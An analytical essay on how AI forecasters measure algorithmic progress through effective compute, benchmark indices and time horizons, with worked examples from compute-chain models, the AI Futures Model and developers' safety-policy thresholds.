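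Ho and Berg repeated this for MATH and for a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They also compared two Claude models, on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Those estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, centred around 10×. With the largest allowance of thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The order of the benchmarks also varied, since the GPT models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH and the Claude models gained more on MATH.

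Ho and Berg compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on all the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others. But the 10× estimate applies only to three science and mathematics benchmarks, which Ho and Berg chose because those had the most data. Converting a 5-point improvement on any other benchmark into compute would require a curve of score against compute for that benchmark.

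Reasoning models barely improved on GeoBench, where the model guesses where someone took a photograph, or on a test of creative writing. This may be because a computer can check a mathematical answer, which gives a clear signal to train on, while good fiction is hard to grade. But that doesn't explain the results on AidanBench, which asks for many creative answers to open-ended questions. Several reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.5 there, though GPT-4.5 is a non-reasoning model known for its writing and was probably trained with more compute. Benchmarks also tend to have answers that are easy to check, so the share of real work that benefits may be smaller than nine tenths.

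About half of the gain for the Claude models came from letting the model think longer when it answers, which made its output 10 to 20 times as long. The efficiency multiplier for such a model therefore depends on a setting that a user can change after training. A forecaster who assigns the whole gain to A needs to state how much thinking the model did.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, puts reinforcement learning among the changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency. That seems too strong for GPQA, where a larger model without reasoning training would presumably have scored higher. But he is right that a compute ratio means little for tasks that older methods couldn't do at any realistic scale.

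### Whether a composite index solves the problem

An index that draws on many tests, such as the ECI, depends less on the oddities of any one of them, but the choice of tests can still change how the models rank.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, according to Epoch AI, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Suppose both models took the same amount of compute to train. Astra's efficiency multiplier would then be higher than Fable 5.1's on the general index and lower in software engineering. Astra's mathematics score is six points above its software engineering score, a gap equivalent to about five months of progress at the index's recent rate of 14 points a year.

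Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* re-estimates models' capabilities in a single field, such as mathematics, using only their results on that field's benchmarks. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in the field to get a score.

A developer's models can keep the same strengths for several generations. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software than their general scores would suggest. They tended to do worse in mathematics, although that gap had shrunk to within a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Shifting weight from mathematics to software benchmarks would therefore make Anthropic look more efficient.

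These scores can't show whether algorithmic progress is faster in mathematics than in software engineering, because the procedure scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The general index can also barely cover a field. It contained so few cybersecurity tests that Epoch AI added 34 more to build a separate score for that field.

Astra scores four points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the ECI. But the two models performed similarly on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the composite Scher used for his estimate, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. The gap also varies between individual tests. In results from Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra scored 69% on automating business workflows and Sol scored 60%, but Sol kept its lead in presenting its work on long office tasks.

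General capability would still lack a unit even if test coverage were better. Epoch AI sets its scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. This choice is arbitrary but harmless, like the zero of the Celsius scale. The spacing between models is a bigger problem because it depends on assuming that every benchmark follows an S-shaped curve of the same basic form. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but widen some gaps and narrow others.

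This doesn't always affect A. Two models that tie on one scale also tie after any stretching of it, so a direct comparison of the compute behind two equally capable models is safe. The main method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is not, because it takes the slope k from Meta's models and uses it to convert the yearly gain of frontier models into compute. Suppose that the right scale would stretch the gaps at the frontier to twice their size and leave those among Meta's models alone. The same scores would then give

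e^(2 × 0.297/0.168) ≈ 34× a year

instead of 6×. No benchmark result can settle which spacing is right, since "twice as large a gain in capability" has no meaning apart from some chosen scale.

### Training aimed at the benchmark

Developers know which benchmarks their customers and competitors look at, and they can train for them. Suppose this raises a model's measured capability by an amount δ above what its general ability would earn. In the straight-line relation between capability and the logarithm of compute, the apparent efficiency multiplier is then too large by a factor of

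e^(δ/k).

With k = 0.168, a δ of 0.1 inflates A by a factor of 1.8, even though it changes scores only slightly. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, such as WinoGrande, a model that should score 50% would score 52.5%.

A constant bonus would raise the measured efficiency of every model equally and leave the growth rate of A unchanged. The measured growth rate is too high only if the bonus increases over time. If the bonus rose by 0.1 a year, a measured rate of 6× would correspond to a true rate of about 3.2×. Such a rise is likely if newer models have had more training of this kind. One commenter on MIRI's analysis added that more test questions leak into the training data over time, though this is probably a minor factor.

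Some evidence suggests that progress has been fastest where developers concentrated their training. According to Epoch AI, the ECI has recently risen 14 points a year, compared with only 6 a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a similar speed-up on four measures and found it on three, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, progress followed a single straight line. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. This may explain the steady trend, but the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models and might not reveal a change.

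The gains in mathematics and programming can be real, since training on many programming problems can make a model much better at programming. That improvement belongs in A when the forecast is of programming scores. But it is an error to measure A on the tasks developers worked hardest on and then apply that estimate to work in general.

### Effective compute in safety policies

AI developers have also used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Thomas Larsen argued against this in a post on the Alignment Forum, based mainly on conversations with Eli Lifland. He objected that people who use the term rarely say which date, scale or benchmark they mean, although the number depends on all three. He also doubted that one number could describe a future system that is better at reasoning than today's models but stores fewer facts.

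Larsen's examples came from the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI at the time. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training would have taken without improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning. It proposed to track this through capabilities such as loss on a test set. Larsen pointed out that this did not specify which older techniques formed the baseline, at what scale to make the comparison, or how to count techniques that improve task scores but not loss. OpenAI promised new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled, but did not define the term.

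Both companies' wording has since changed. In March 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds still referred to a dramatic acceleration in "the rate of effective scaling", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the corresponding test is whether progress in AI's "aggregate capabilities" has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is automating research. A footnote gives an example using effective compute. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3× in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is 9×, and doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years' growth, or about 81×, into one year.

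This is clearer than the old definition, but neither the threshold nor the footnote specifies how to measure aggregate capabilities. The example is also sensitive to the assumed growth of A. If A grows 20× a year, one of the estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the scaleup would be 60× in a normal year and 3,600× in a year at double the rate.

OpenAI now describes its risk levels by what a model can do. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out two levels, "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could open new ones. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the compute thresholds in laws such as the EU's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework will probably change again, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI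 was preparing another version.

Larsen proposed using benchmark scores directly instead. A developer could regularly run a cheap test such as MMLU or GPQA and carry out its full safety evaluations after every improvement of, say, five percentage points. Anyone could understand this rule, and it would still work if developers changed how they build models. Anthropic seems to have moved some way in this direction. Its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview used an ECI-like index built from internal and external benchmarks, according to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

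Larsen accepted the objection that a developer can manipulate a benchmark score more easily than a count of operations, but replied that effective compute has the same weakness because its value also comes from a benchmark. A company could make a model do badly on the benchmark and then claim that its effective compute had hardly grown. A model that already scores 96% also can't improve by another five points, so a rule based on one benchmark would need regular replacement.

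A reader in the discussion asked why developers shouldn't simply count the actual operations, since that number is a matter of fact. The reply was that two models trained with the same number of FLOP can differ greatly in capability if one uses much better algorithms, and that a safety rule should follow the risk as closely as possible. With either measure, physical or effective compute, nobody can predict what a model trained with 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP will be able to do, and dangerous abilities could appear within a fourfold increase in compute.

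Even so, a developer can calculate the physical compute of a run before it starts, but can't get a benchmark score until there is a model to test. So the developer could use physical compute to schedule cheap benchmarks during training, and use those scores to decide when to run the expensive evaluations, without estimating A for either step.

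## When a compute-based forecast only repeats the capability trend

To predict the scores of AI models that nobody has begun to train, many forecasters use a compute-chain model and infer its rate of algorithmic progress from past scores. As long as compute keeps growing at its past rate, the compute-chain model gives the same prediction as a straight line through those scores.

### Why the terms cancel

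Let y be the yearly growth of a capability measure, c the growth of training compute and g the growth of the efficiency multiplier A, all in natural logarithms. (Growth of 1 then means multiplying by e, or about 2.7, every year.) If the compute elasticity is γ, past growth was

y = γ(c + g).

Forecasters can't observe g, so they take some value of γ and solve for g:

g = y/γ − c.

This is the residual estimate of algorithmic progress. For the forecast, they assume that compute and algorithms will go on growing at the same rates, and put both rates back into the first equation:

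γ(c + g) = γ(c + y/γ − c) = y.

The predicted growth rate of capability equals its past growth rate, whatever the values of γ and c. If the training records overstate c by 0.5 a year, the estimate of g is 0.5 a year too low, and the forecast does not change.

METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so y is about 1.19, or growth of 3.3× a year. If training compute grew 3.9× a year (c = 1.35) and γ is 0.454, close to the inputs of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, then g = 1.19/0.454 − 1.35 ≈ 1.27, so algorithms improve roughly 3.5× a year. If γ is half as large, g is about 3.9, or 49× a year. After five years, the larger estimate gives an efficiency multiplier almost 500,000 times the smaller one, but both forecasts have the time horizon growing 3.3× a year.

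A curved capability map doesn't avoid the problem. Let F be any function that rises with effective compute, and let F⁻¹(Y) be the effective compute at which F gives the score Y. For each past date, the forecaster can set

A = F⁻¹(Y) / C.

Then F(A × C) equals the observed score on every date. Any increasing F and any record of compute will fit the past perfectly, so the fit is no evidence for any of them. If the forecaster extends the logarithm of effective compute in a straight line, the predicted scores follow the shape of F, and anyone could plot the same curve against the date without using compute.

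### When compute growth slows

Now suppose that the growth of training compute halves, from 1.35 to 0.675 (about 2× a year). If algorithms go on improving at the old rate, the time horizon grows at

γ(0.675 + g) = y − 0.675γ.

But if algorithmic progress depends on compute and slows in the same proportion, everything inside the bracket halves, and the time horizon grows at y/2.

| Scenario | γ | Growth of the time horizon | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
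|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stays on trend | Either value | 1.19 | 7 months | 380× |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms unaffected | 0.227 | 1.04 | 8 months | 180× |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms unaffected | 0.454 | 0.88 | 9 months | 83× |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms slow in proportion | Either value | 0.60 | 14 months | 20× |

Halving γ now roughly doubles the five-year forecast, but switching between the two assumptions about algorithms changes it by a factor of four to nine.

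Neither formula contains g. A forecaster who thinks algorithmic progress is independent of compute needs only y, γ and the expected change in compute growth, and one who thinks it slows in proportion to compute growth doesn't need γ either. The disputed rate of algorithmic progress affects the forecast only through the value of γ that goes with it.

### A forecast in which algorithms depend on compute

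Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assume a proportional slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which they wrote in November 2025. They start from two trends that both looked steady: METR's time horizon, and the total compute that OpenAI used for research and development (R&D), which covers both training and experiments. They then write the time horizon as Y = F(A × C), where F can be any smooth function, and add an equation for A that economists use to describe how research produces ideas:

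dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ) × X^λ.

X is the compute that a developer uses for experiments. The exponent λ measures how strongly experiments speed up progress, and φ measures how much harder further improvements become as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate

g ∝ X^λ / A^φ.

If experimental compute grows steadily, g rises whenever the numerator grows faster than the denominator and falls whenever it grows more slowly. It therefore settles where the two grow equally fast, which is where φ × g equals λ times the growth of X:

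g = (λ/φ) × growth of X.

Whitfill's team calculates that g would cover half the distance to this level within months, because compute is growing so quickly. The team also assumes that training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, so both grow at the same rate c. The time horizon then grows at

y = γ(1 + λ/φ) × c.

The product γ(1 + λ/φ) is a single constant, and dividing past y by past c gives its value. The forecasting formula is therefore

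future growth of the time horizon = (past y / past c) × future c.

A has dropped out, along with γ, λ and φ. In an appendix, the team calculates algorithmic progress of 3.5× a year, but the forecast doesn't use this figure.

The proportionality comes from the ideas equation, in which experimental compute is the only input, and not from the data. Two steady trends over the same years would look the same if algorithms had improved for reasons unrelated to compute. The equation also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AIs doing research improve algorithms faster and faster without more compute, and Whitfill's team says the forecast holds only until one begins. When the team adds human researchers as an input, growing 1.6× a year as OpenAI's staff has, halving compute growth still lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

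The formula also works only if γ stays constant as compute grows, which requires F to be a power law, a straight line on logarithmic axes. Whitfill's team tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. They measured the Llama models' time horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred those of the Qwen models from benchmark scores. They then fitted a separate line for each combination of family and benchmark, all with the same slope.

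The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within these groups (R² = 0.906). The points levelled off a little at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so larger models had less data per parameter. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's training compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, which raised R² to 0.949.

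The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute and estimates γ from models with the same algorithms instead of from the trend over time. But most of its 30 data points are scores of the same few Qwen models on different benchmarks, and a gently curved line fits even better, with an R² of 0.972. Whitfill's team calls the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive. The test also provides no support for the ideas equation, because γ could be constant no matter how algorithms improve.

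The team estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the capability trend continued. It would reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than on the trend.

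Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require happens in the slow period. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone then one year away takes two years, and one four years away takes eight.

Another version of the forecast uses the curved line, so γ falls as compute grows:

γ = b × C^ρ, with ρ below zero.

The team then refits λ/φ to past time horizons, and week-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two. The extra five years of delay therefore depend on a slight bend in the data from two model families, neither of which is anywhere near completing week-long tasks. Whitfill's team treats the delay in the main forecast as a minimum if returns to compute are falling and a maximum if they are rising.

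### Four ways out of the circle

A compute-chain model can add information beyond the capability trend if compute departs from its past trend, if the growth of A is estimated from other data, if the model forecasts an outside anchor instead of a score, or if independent evidence determines the curvature of the capability map.

Compute will probably stop following its trend, for two reasons that nobody could learn from a chart of past scores. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the wait for a data centre costing $10 billion to $30 billion at two to three years, and for a new chip factory at four to five. Longer training runs have also contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that contribution to end around 2027 because runs of more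 than about nine months make little economic sense.

Recent models provide a partial test of what happens off trend, because capability growth sped up while growth in training compute did not. METR (2026) reported that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after it published the measure, but warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months, or about 10× growth a year, with no faster growth in compute costs. GPT-5 even used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

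This is evidence against strict proportionality. OpenAI's R&D compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate up to 2025, so the formula would require R&D compute to have also grown about 10× a year. R&D compute may have sped up somewhat, since Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* points out that companies kept building data centres while training compute grew more slowly, which left more compute for experiments. But a speed-up that large would have been hard to miss in the companies' spending.

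The residual estimate, by contrast, fits the new data by rising from 3.5× to 41× a year, with y at 2.3 and γ and c as before. It would have fit any other growth rate too, so the new figure doesn't explain why progress sped up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used better information about one company, including its training compute, staffing and unreleased models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Its estimates ranged from 1.1× to 2.9×, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance.

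Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a reason to give them more compute for experiments, but Tadepalli counts that compute separately from AI's share. The calculation assumes that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, though Tadepalli says the result doesn't depend on this exact formula. So even with access to company data, the split depends on an assumption about how research works. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

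Large cuts in compute raise a further difficulty, which *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* works through. Suppose C is all the training compute a company has ever spent, and the company suddenly loses nine tenths of its compute. Dividing C by ten would imply that its capability collapses overnight, as if it had lost its best model. Leaving C alone while algorithmic efficiency, A, keeps growing would imply that progress slows by only about half or less, because the calculation applies each new algorithm even to training done years before its invention.

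The post solves this by multiplying A by the compute spent at each moment and adding up the results, so that a new algorithm benefits only later training. In a version of the AI Futures Model with this change, the tenfold cut makes progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The definition of effective compute therefore changes the forecast for this cut severalfold, although it makes no difference to a forecast in which the trend continues.

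Taking A from other data also breaks the circle, and makes it possible for the chain to be wrong. For example, Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at about 3× a year from how well models predict text, without using time horizons. Combining that rate with the γ and c of the worked example gives

0.454 × (1.35 + 1.10) = 1.11,

or growth of 3.0× a year in the time horizon. The actual rate up to 2025 was 3.3×, so the chain does well. It then misses the 10× a year since 2024. But this is a weak test, because Ho and colleagues' interval runs from 1.5× to 64× a year, which gives anything from 2.2× to 12× a year for the time horizon. Both the old trend and the new one fit inside that range.

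An outside anchor, such as Cotra's estimates from biology, gives a threshold in FLOP that doesn't come from benchmark scores. γ then no longer cancels, which can make the forecast worse if A is still a residual. Effective compute grows at c + g = y/γ, so any error in γ changes the forecast date. If γ is 0.454, effective compute grows 14× a year and reaches a threshold a million times today's level in 5.3 years. Halving γ shortens that to 2.6 years.

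Forecasters can avoid this sensitivity by defining the threshold through the capability measure itself, but then they are back in the circle. If today's time horizon is H and the target is H*, the distance to the target in effective compute is ln(H*/H)/γ. Dividing by the growth of effective compute gives the waiting time:

[ln(H*/H)/γ] / (y/γ) = ln(H*/H) / y.

Direct extrapolation gives the same date. The AI Futures Project starts from such a threshold in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It sets the effective compute required for artificial general intelligence by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which it considers better evidence than comparisons with the human brain. The full model departs from the trend by adding expected changes in compute, feedback from AI research, and a curved relationship between effective compute and capability.

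The curvature can have a large effect. In a discussion with the critic titotal, a commenter changed the AI Futures Model so that every doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of progress in effective compute, instead of less each time. The change moved the model's date for fully automated coding to 2042, while the AI Futures Project had given 2032 for a similar milestone.

Independent evidence about this curvature is limited and doesn't clearly favour the default setting. Results from the Llama and Qwen models weakly suggest that each doubling of the time horizon takes more compute as models grow, at least when the algorithms stay the same. Mertens and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect of compute on MMLU-Pro scores in later periods, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The initial effect was 0.64, with a standard error of 0.25, so the test could have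 missed a substantial change.

### Extrapolation in disguise

Many compute-chain models are arguably just trend extrapolations. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends the long-run METR trend without a compute variable and reaches month-long tasks at the end of 2029. Whitfill's team gets the same year when compute stays on trend. The additional parameters don't improve that forecast, and they add places where the forecaster's judgement can look like measurement.

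The history of the AI Futures Model supports this criticism. Its December 2025 version forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the previous version did. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the forecasters' views shifted more because of changes to the modelling, mostly of how AI speeds up research, than because of new evidence. Lifland then moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages.

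As Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, much of the residual comes from better data. A forecaster who extends g into the 2030s therefore assumes that data will keep improving at the same rate, without having examined the supply of data.

titotal asked for such models to be validated against data, and thought METR's simple extrapolation looked good in comparison. Epoch AI has a suitable method. It fitted eight types of curve to past scores up to a given date, checked how well each predicted the scores that followed, and then moved the date forward and repeated the exercise. None of the eight used compute, but a compute chain could enter the same contest. It would have to cover a period in which compute left its trend, since otherwise the chain and the line would make the same predictions.

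The best reply to the critic is that extending a trend line also relies on unstated assumptions about compute and algorithms. Suppose again that compute growth halves, from 1.35 to 0.675. For the time horizon to stay on its trend, c + g can't change, so g has to rise by 0.675. The yearly gain from algorithms and data must nearly double, from 3.5× to 7× if γ is 0.454, or from 49× to 96× if γ is half as large. The required increase is the same for every γ, so this conclusion holds even if nobody knows how fast algorithms are improving.

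Someone who extends the trend line through a compute slowdown is therefore assuming that algorithmic progress will speed up at the right time and by the right amount. That assumption isn't absurd, since progress sped up after 2024 without faster growth in training compute. But the forecaster should have to defend it, and the decomposition makes that possible by showing exactly how much faster algorithms would have to improve.

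The reply works best when a forecaster publishes the plain extrapolation next to the compute-based date. For month-long tasks, Whitfill et al. gave 2029 from the plain extrapolation and 2033 from their compute-based model. Readers can see that the model adds four years and trace the delay to OpenAI's spending projections and the assumption that algorithmic progress slows as compute growth slows.

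## Forecasts that model algorithmic progress from its own inputs

Extending the past growth of the efficiency multiplier, A, makes sense only if the causes of that growth continue as before. Some forecasters therefore model those causes, which include researchers, experiments and, increasingly, the labour of AI systems. In such a model, A can grow faster than it ever has while compute stays on trend, because AI takes over part of the research. The most detailed example is the AI Futures Model, which Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in December 2025.

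### The AI Futures Model step by step

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. Predicting when it will arrive requires knowing how much effective compute it needs and how fast effective compute will grow.

The model measures effective compute relative to present-day methods, so A is 1 today. To estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require, the forecasters take METR's chart of time horizon against release date and replace each date with their estimate of effective compute on that date. They then extend the curve to the time horizon they think an Automated Coder would have. Brendan Halstead, one of the developers, explained in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the model uses time horizon only for this.

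If the forecasters have overestimated the past growth of effective compute, the requirement comes out too high in the same proportion. The two errors cancel for as long as growth continues at the old rate, just as they do with a residual estimate. But the rest of the model is there to work out how growth will change:

1. Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do. Human programmers move to the tasks that remain, which become a bottleneck because extra work on one task hardly makes up for a lack of it on another.
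2. Coding labour and experimental compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. Both bring diminishing returns. Ten times as many coders working in parallel count as only about three times as many.
3. Research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much the company gains from each one. A top human researcher has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. AI taste improves with effective compute, and AIs replace the researchers they surpass.
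4. Experiments multiplied by taste give research effort, which raises A.
5. The new A, multiplied by training compute, gives a new level of effective compute, and the cycle starts again.

The fourth step uses the equation

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ) × research effort,

which is the ideas equation of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* with the same difficulty exponent φ but a broader input than experimental compute.

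Details of this cycle can shift the forecast by years. With median parameters, the new model predicts a superhuman coder (a slightly more demanding milestone) in December 2031, while the model behind *AI 2027* predicted January 2027. About two of the five added years arise because AI speeds up research less before that milestone in the new model, partly because the older model ignored diminishing returns. Including experimental compute as an input adds about another year, and slower projected growth in compute and staff adds one more.

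Past data can't test the cycle well because the cycle had hardly begun when they were collected. Lifland's December parameters assumed that AI sped up software research by only 1.1×. The forecasters say that many of their parameters are intuitive guesses. Several of the others come from the capability trend or from scores.

| Parameter | Main source |
|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | METR's measurements |
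| How much easier each doubling gets | The same measurements, plus intuition |
| Time horizon of an Automated Coder | Judgement |
| Recent growth of A | Estimates such as Lifland's earlier pooled one, mostly from past models' scores |
| Current speed-up of coding by AI | Trials, staff surveys and judgement |
| Growth of AI research taste | How fast AIs have passed through the human range on other measures |
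| Value of more compute or more labour | Estimates of how a company would do with ten times the compute or unlimited labour |

### When doublings get easier

The second row of the table has the largest effect on the date. Let each doubling of the time horizon take d times as much progress in effective compute (in orders of magnitude) as the doubling before it. Then n doublings take

(1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

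times as much as the first one, or simply n times as much if d is 1. Suppose that the time horizon is half an hour today, that the next doubling will take 4.5 months and that effective compute grows steadily. A time horizon of one working year is then 12 doublings away, and one of 125 years is 19 away.

| Progress per doubling, relative to the last (d) | Wait for a one-year time horizon | Wait for a 125-year time horizon |
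|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 years | 7.1 years |
| 0.95 | 3.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 0.9 | 2.7 years | 3.2 years |

Both targets come from the forecasters. In December, Lifland required a time horizon of around 125 years at 80% reliability for an Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo has since settled on one year. This disagreement amounts to about half a year if d is 0.9, and more than two and a half years if every doubling takes the same amount of progress.

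The full model responds in the same way. With Kokotajlo's settings, it predicted an Automated Coder in 2029 if doublings get easier and in 2034 if they stay equal. Shortening his doubling time to about four months, the faster pace seen in recent models, moved the 2034 date to 2030. When one of the developers set d to 0.99 in the online version, the model predicted January 2040. METR says that varying this parameter alone can produce dates from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on its value.

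Kokotajlo's main reason for expecting doublings to get easier is theoretical. If an AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, which steady doubling never reaches. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* argues that this somewhat begs the question. The argument assumes that superintelligence will arrive, so it can do little to persuade anyone who doubts that. It also doesn't show when the curve starts to bend, and Kokotajlo allows that the change could be a sudden jump.

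The measurements are also too imprecise to settle the matter. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Kokotajlo himself doesn't read the faster growth since 2024 as the start of the bend. Other benchmarks sped up too, including ones nobody expects to go to infinity, and companies had just begun to scale up reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same pace.

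The first revision shows how directly the forecast depends on the trend. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, after METR changed its test suite and measured three new models. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. None of the main reasons for the change concerned compute, staff or research productivity.

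### "General capabilities" instead of effective compute

One commenter on the December post suggested reading "effective compute" as "general capabilities", in order to separate how capability relates to time horizon from how it relates to automating AI research. The model ties the two relationships together, but the argument about infinite time horizons concerns only the relationship with time horizon. Suppose that an Automated Coder needs capability level 4, and that the forecaster had expected the time horizon to reach some target at that level. If the forecaster then learns that the time horizon will reach the target at level 2, that is no reason to expect an Automated Coder at level 2.

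One of the model's authors replied that a very long time horizon is direct evidence that an AI can do all the coding. But hardly any programming task takes a person 125 years, so Lifland's figure for the required time horizon looks more like a proxy for high capability than a description of programmers' work, and the commenter's objection applies to proxies. The commenter thought that accepting the objection would make the forecast slightly later.

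The suggested wording also shows that the model is circular in the step that sets the requirement. The forecasters could replace "effective compute" there with "general capabilities", or with any other steadily rising quantity, and get the same result. Halstead wrote that the team would like to interpret effective compute as abstract capability "or ECI or something". A later revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), does this by treating the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. It sets the line so that today's effective compute corresponds to 161 points and its current growth to 15 points a year.

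With the line fixed in this way, the estimated growth of effective compute does not affect next year's predicted score. At Lifland's earlier rate of 28× a year, or 1.45 orders of magnitude, each order of magnitude is worth about 10 points. At 18× a year, his figure before the final adjustment, each is worth about 12. Both versions predict a score of 176 a year later if growth continues. The update also acknowledges that effective compute cannot be defined without some measure of capability, and its website now shows the ECI by default.

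Forecasters infer much of effective compute, as a comparison in the December discussion illustrates. By the model's estimate, GPT-5 had 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. GPT-5's physical training compute was about 10^26 FLOP, far less than 10,000 times GPT-4's, so most of the increase has to come from A.

But "general capabilities" can't replace effective compute throughout the model, because the term includes no quantity that would shrink if a company bought fewer chips. Steps 2 and 5 of the cycle do include such a quantity, so the forecast can respond to a slowdown in chip purchases. The requirement is circular, but the model's account of how compute and research effort will change can add something to the trend.

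Another commenter doubted that even this part helps before AI has taken over coding. The commenter found that semiconductor performance tracked time slightly more closely than it tracked cumulative investment, so a forecaster in 1990 might have done better by simply extrapolating the trend over time. A reply cited Nagy and colleagues (2013), who compared the two approaches for 62 technologies and found that cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. The difference was small because production usually grows exponentially, which makes the two approaches hard to tell apart. AI forecasters have the same difficulty with compute.

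### Removing time horizon from the model

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, summarised the model's equations in the same discussion and asked how its assumptions would look without time horizon. He was bothered by the huge uncertainty about whether doublings of time horizon get easier. He and the AI Futures Project have both since tried leaving time horizon out.

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5* revision adds two alternatives, of which its forecasters prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. If U is today's uplift, U* the uplift at which an Automated Coder has arrived and T the doubling time, the wait is

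T × log₂[(U* − 1)/(U − 1)].

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2× today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20×, which imply a wait of 21 months. The target is easier to judge than a time horizon, but today's uplift is uncertain. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4×, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's lower bound is 1.04×, which would lengthen the wait to 44 months, but it comes from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect.

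This formula doesn't include compute, so it directly extrapolates a different measure. The full model does use compute. It uses the present growth of uplift to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then projects how long the company will take to reach that level. The other alternative does the same with revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points.

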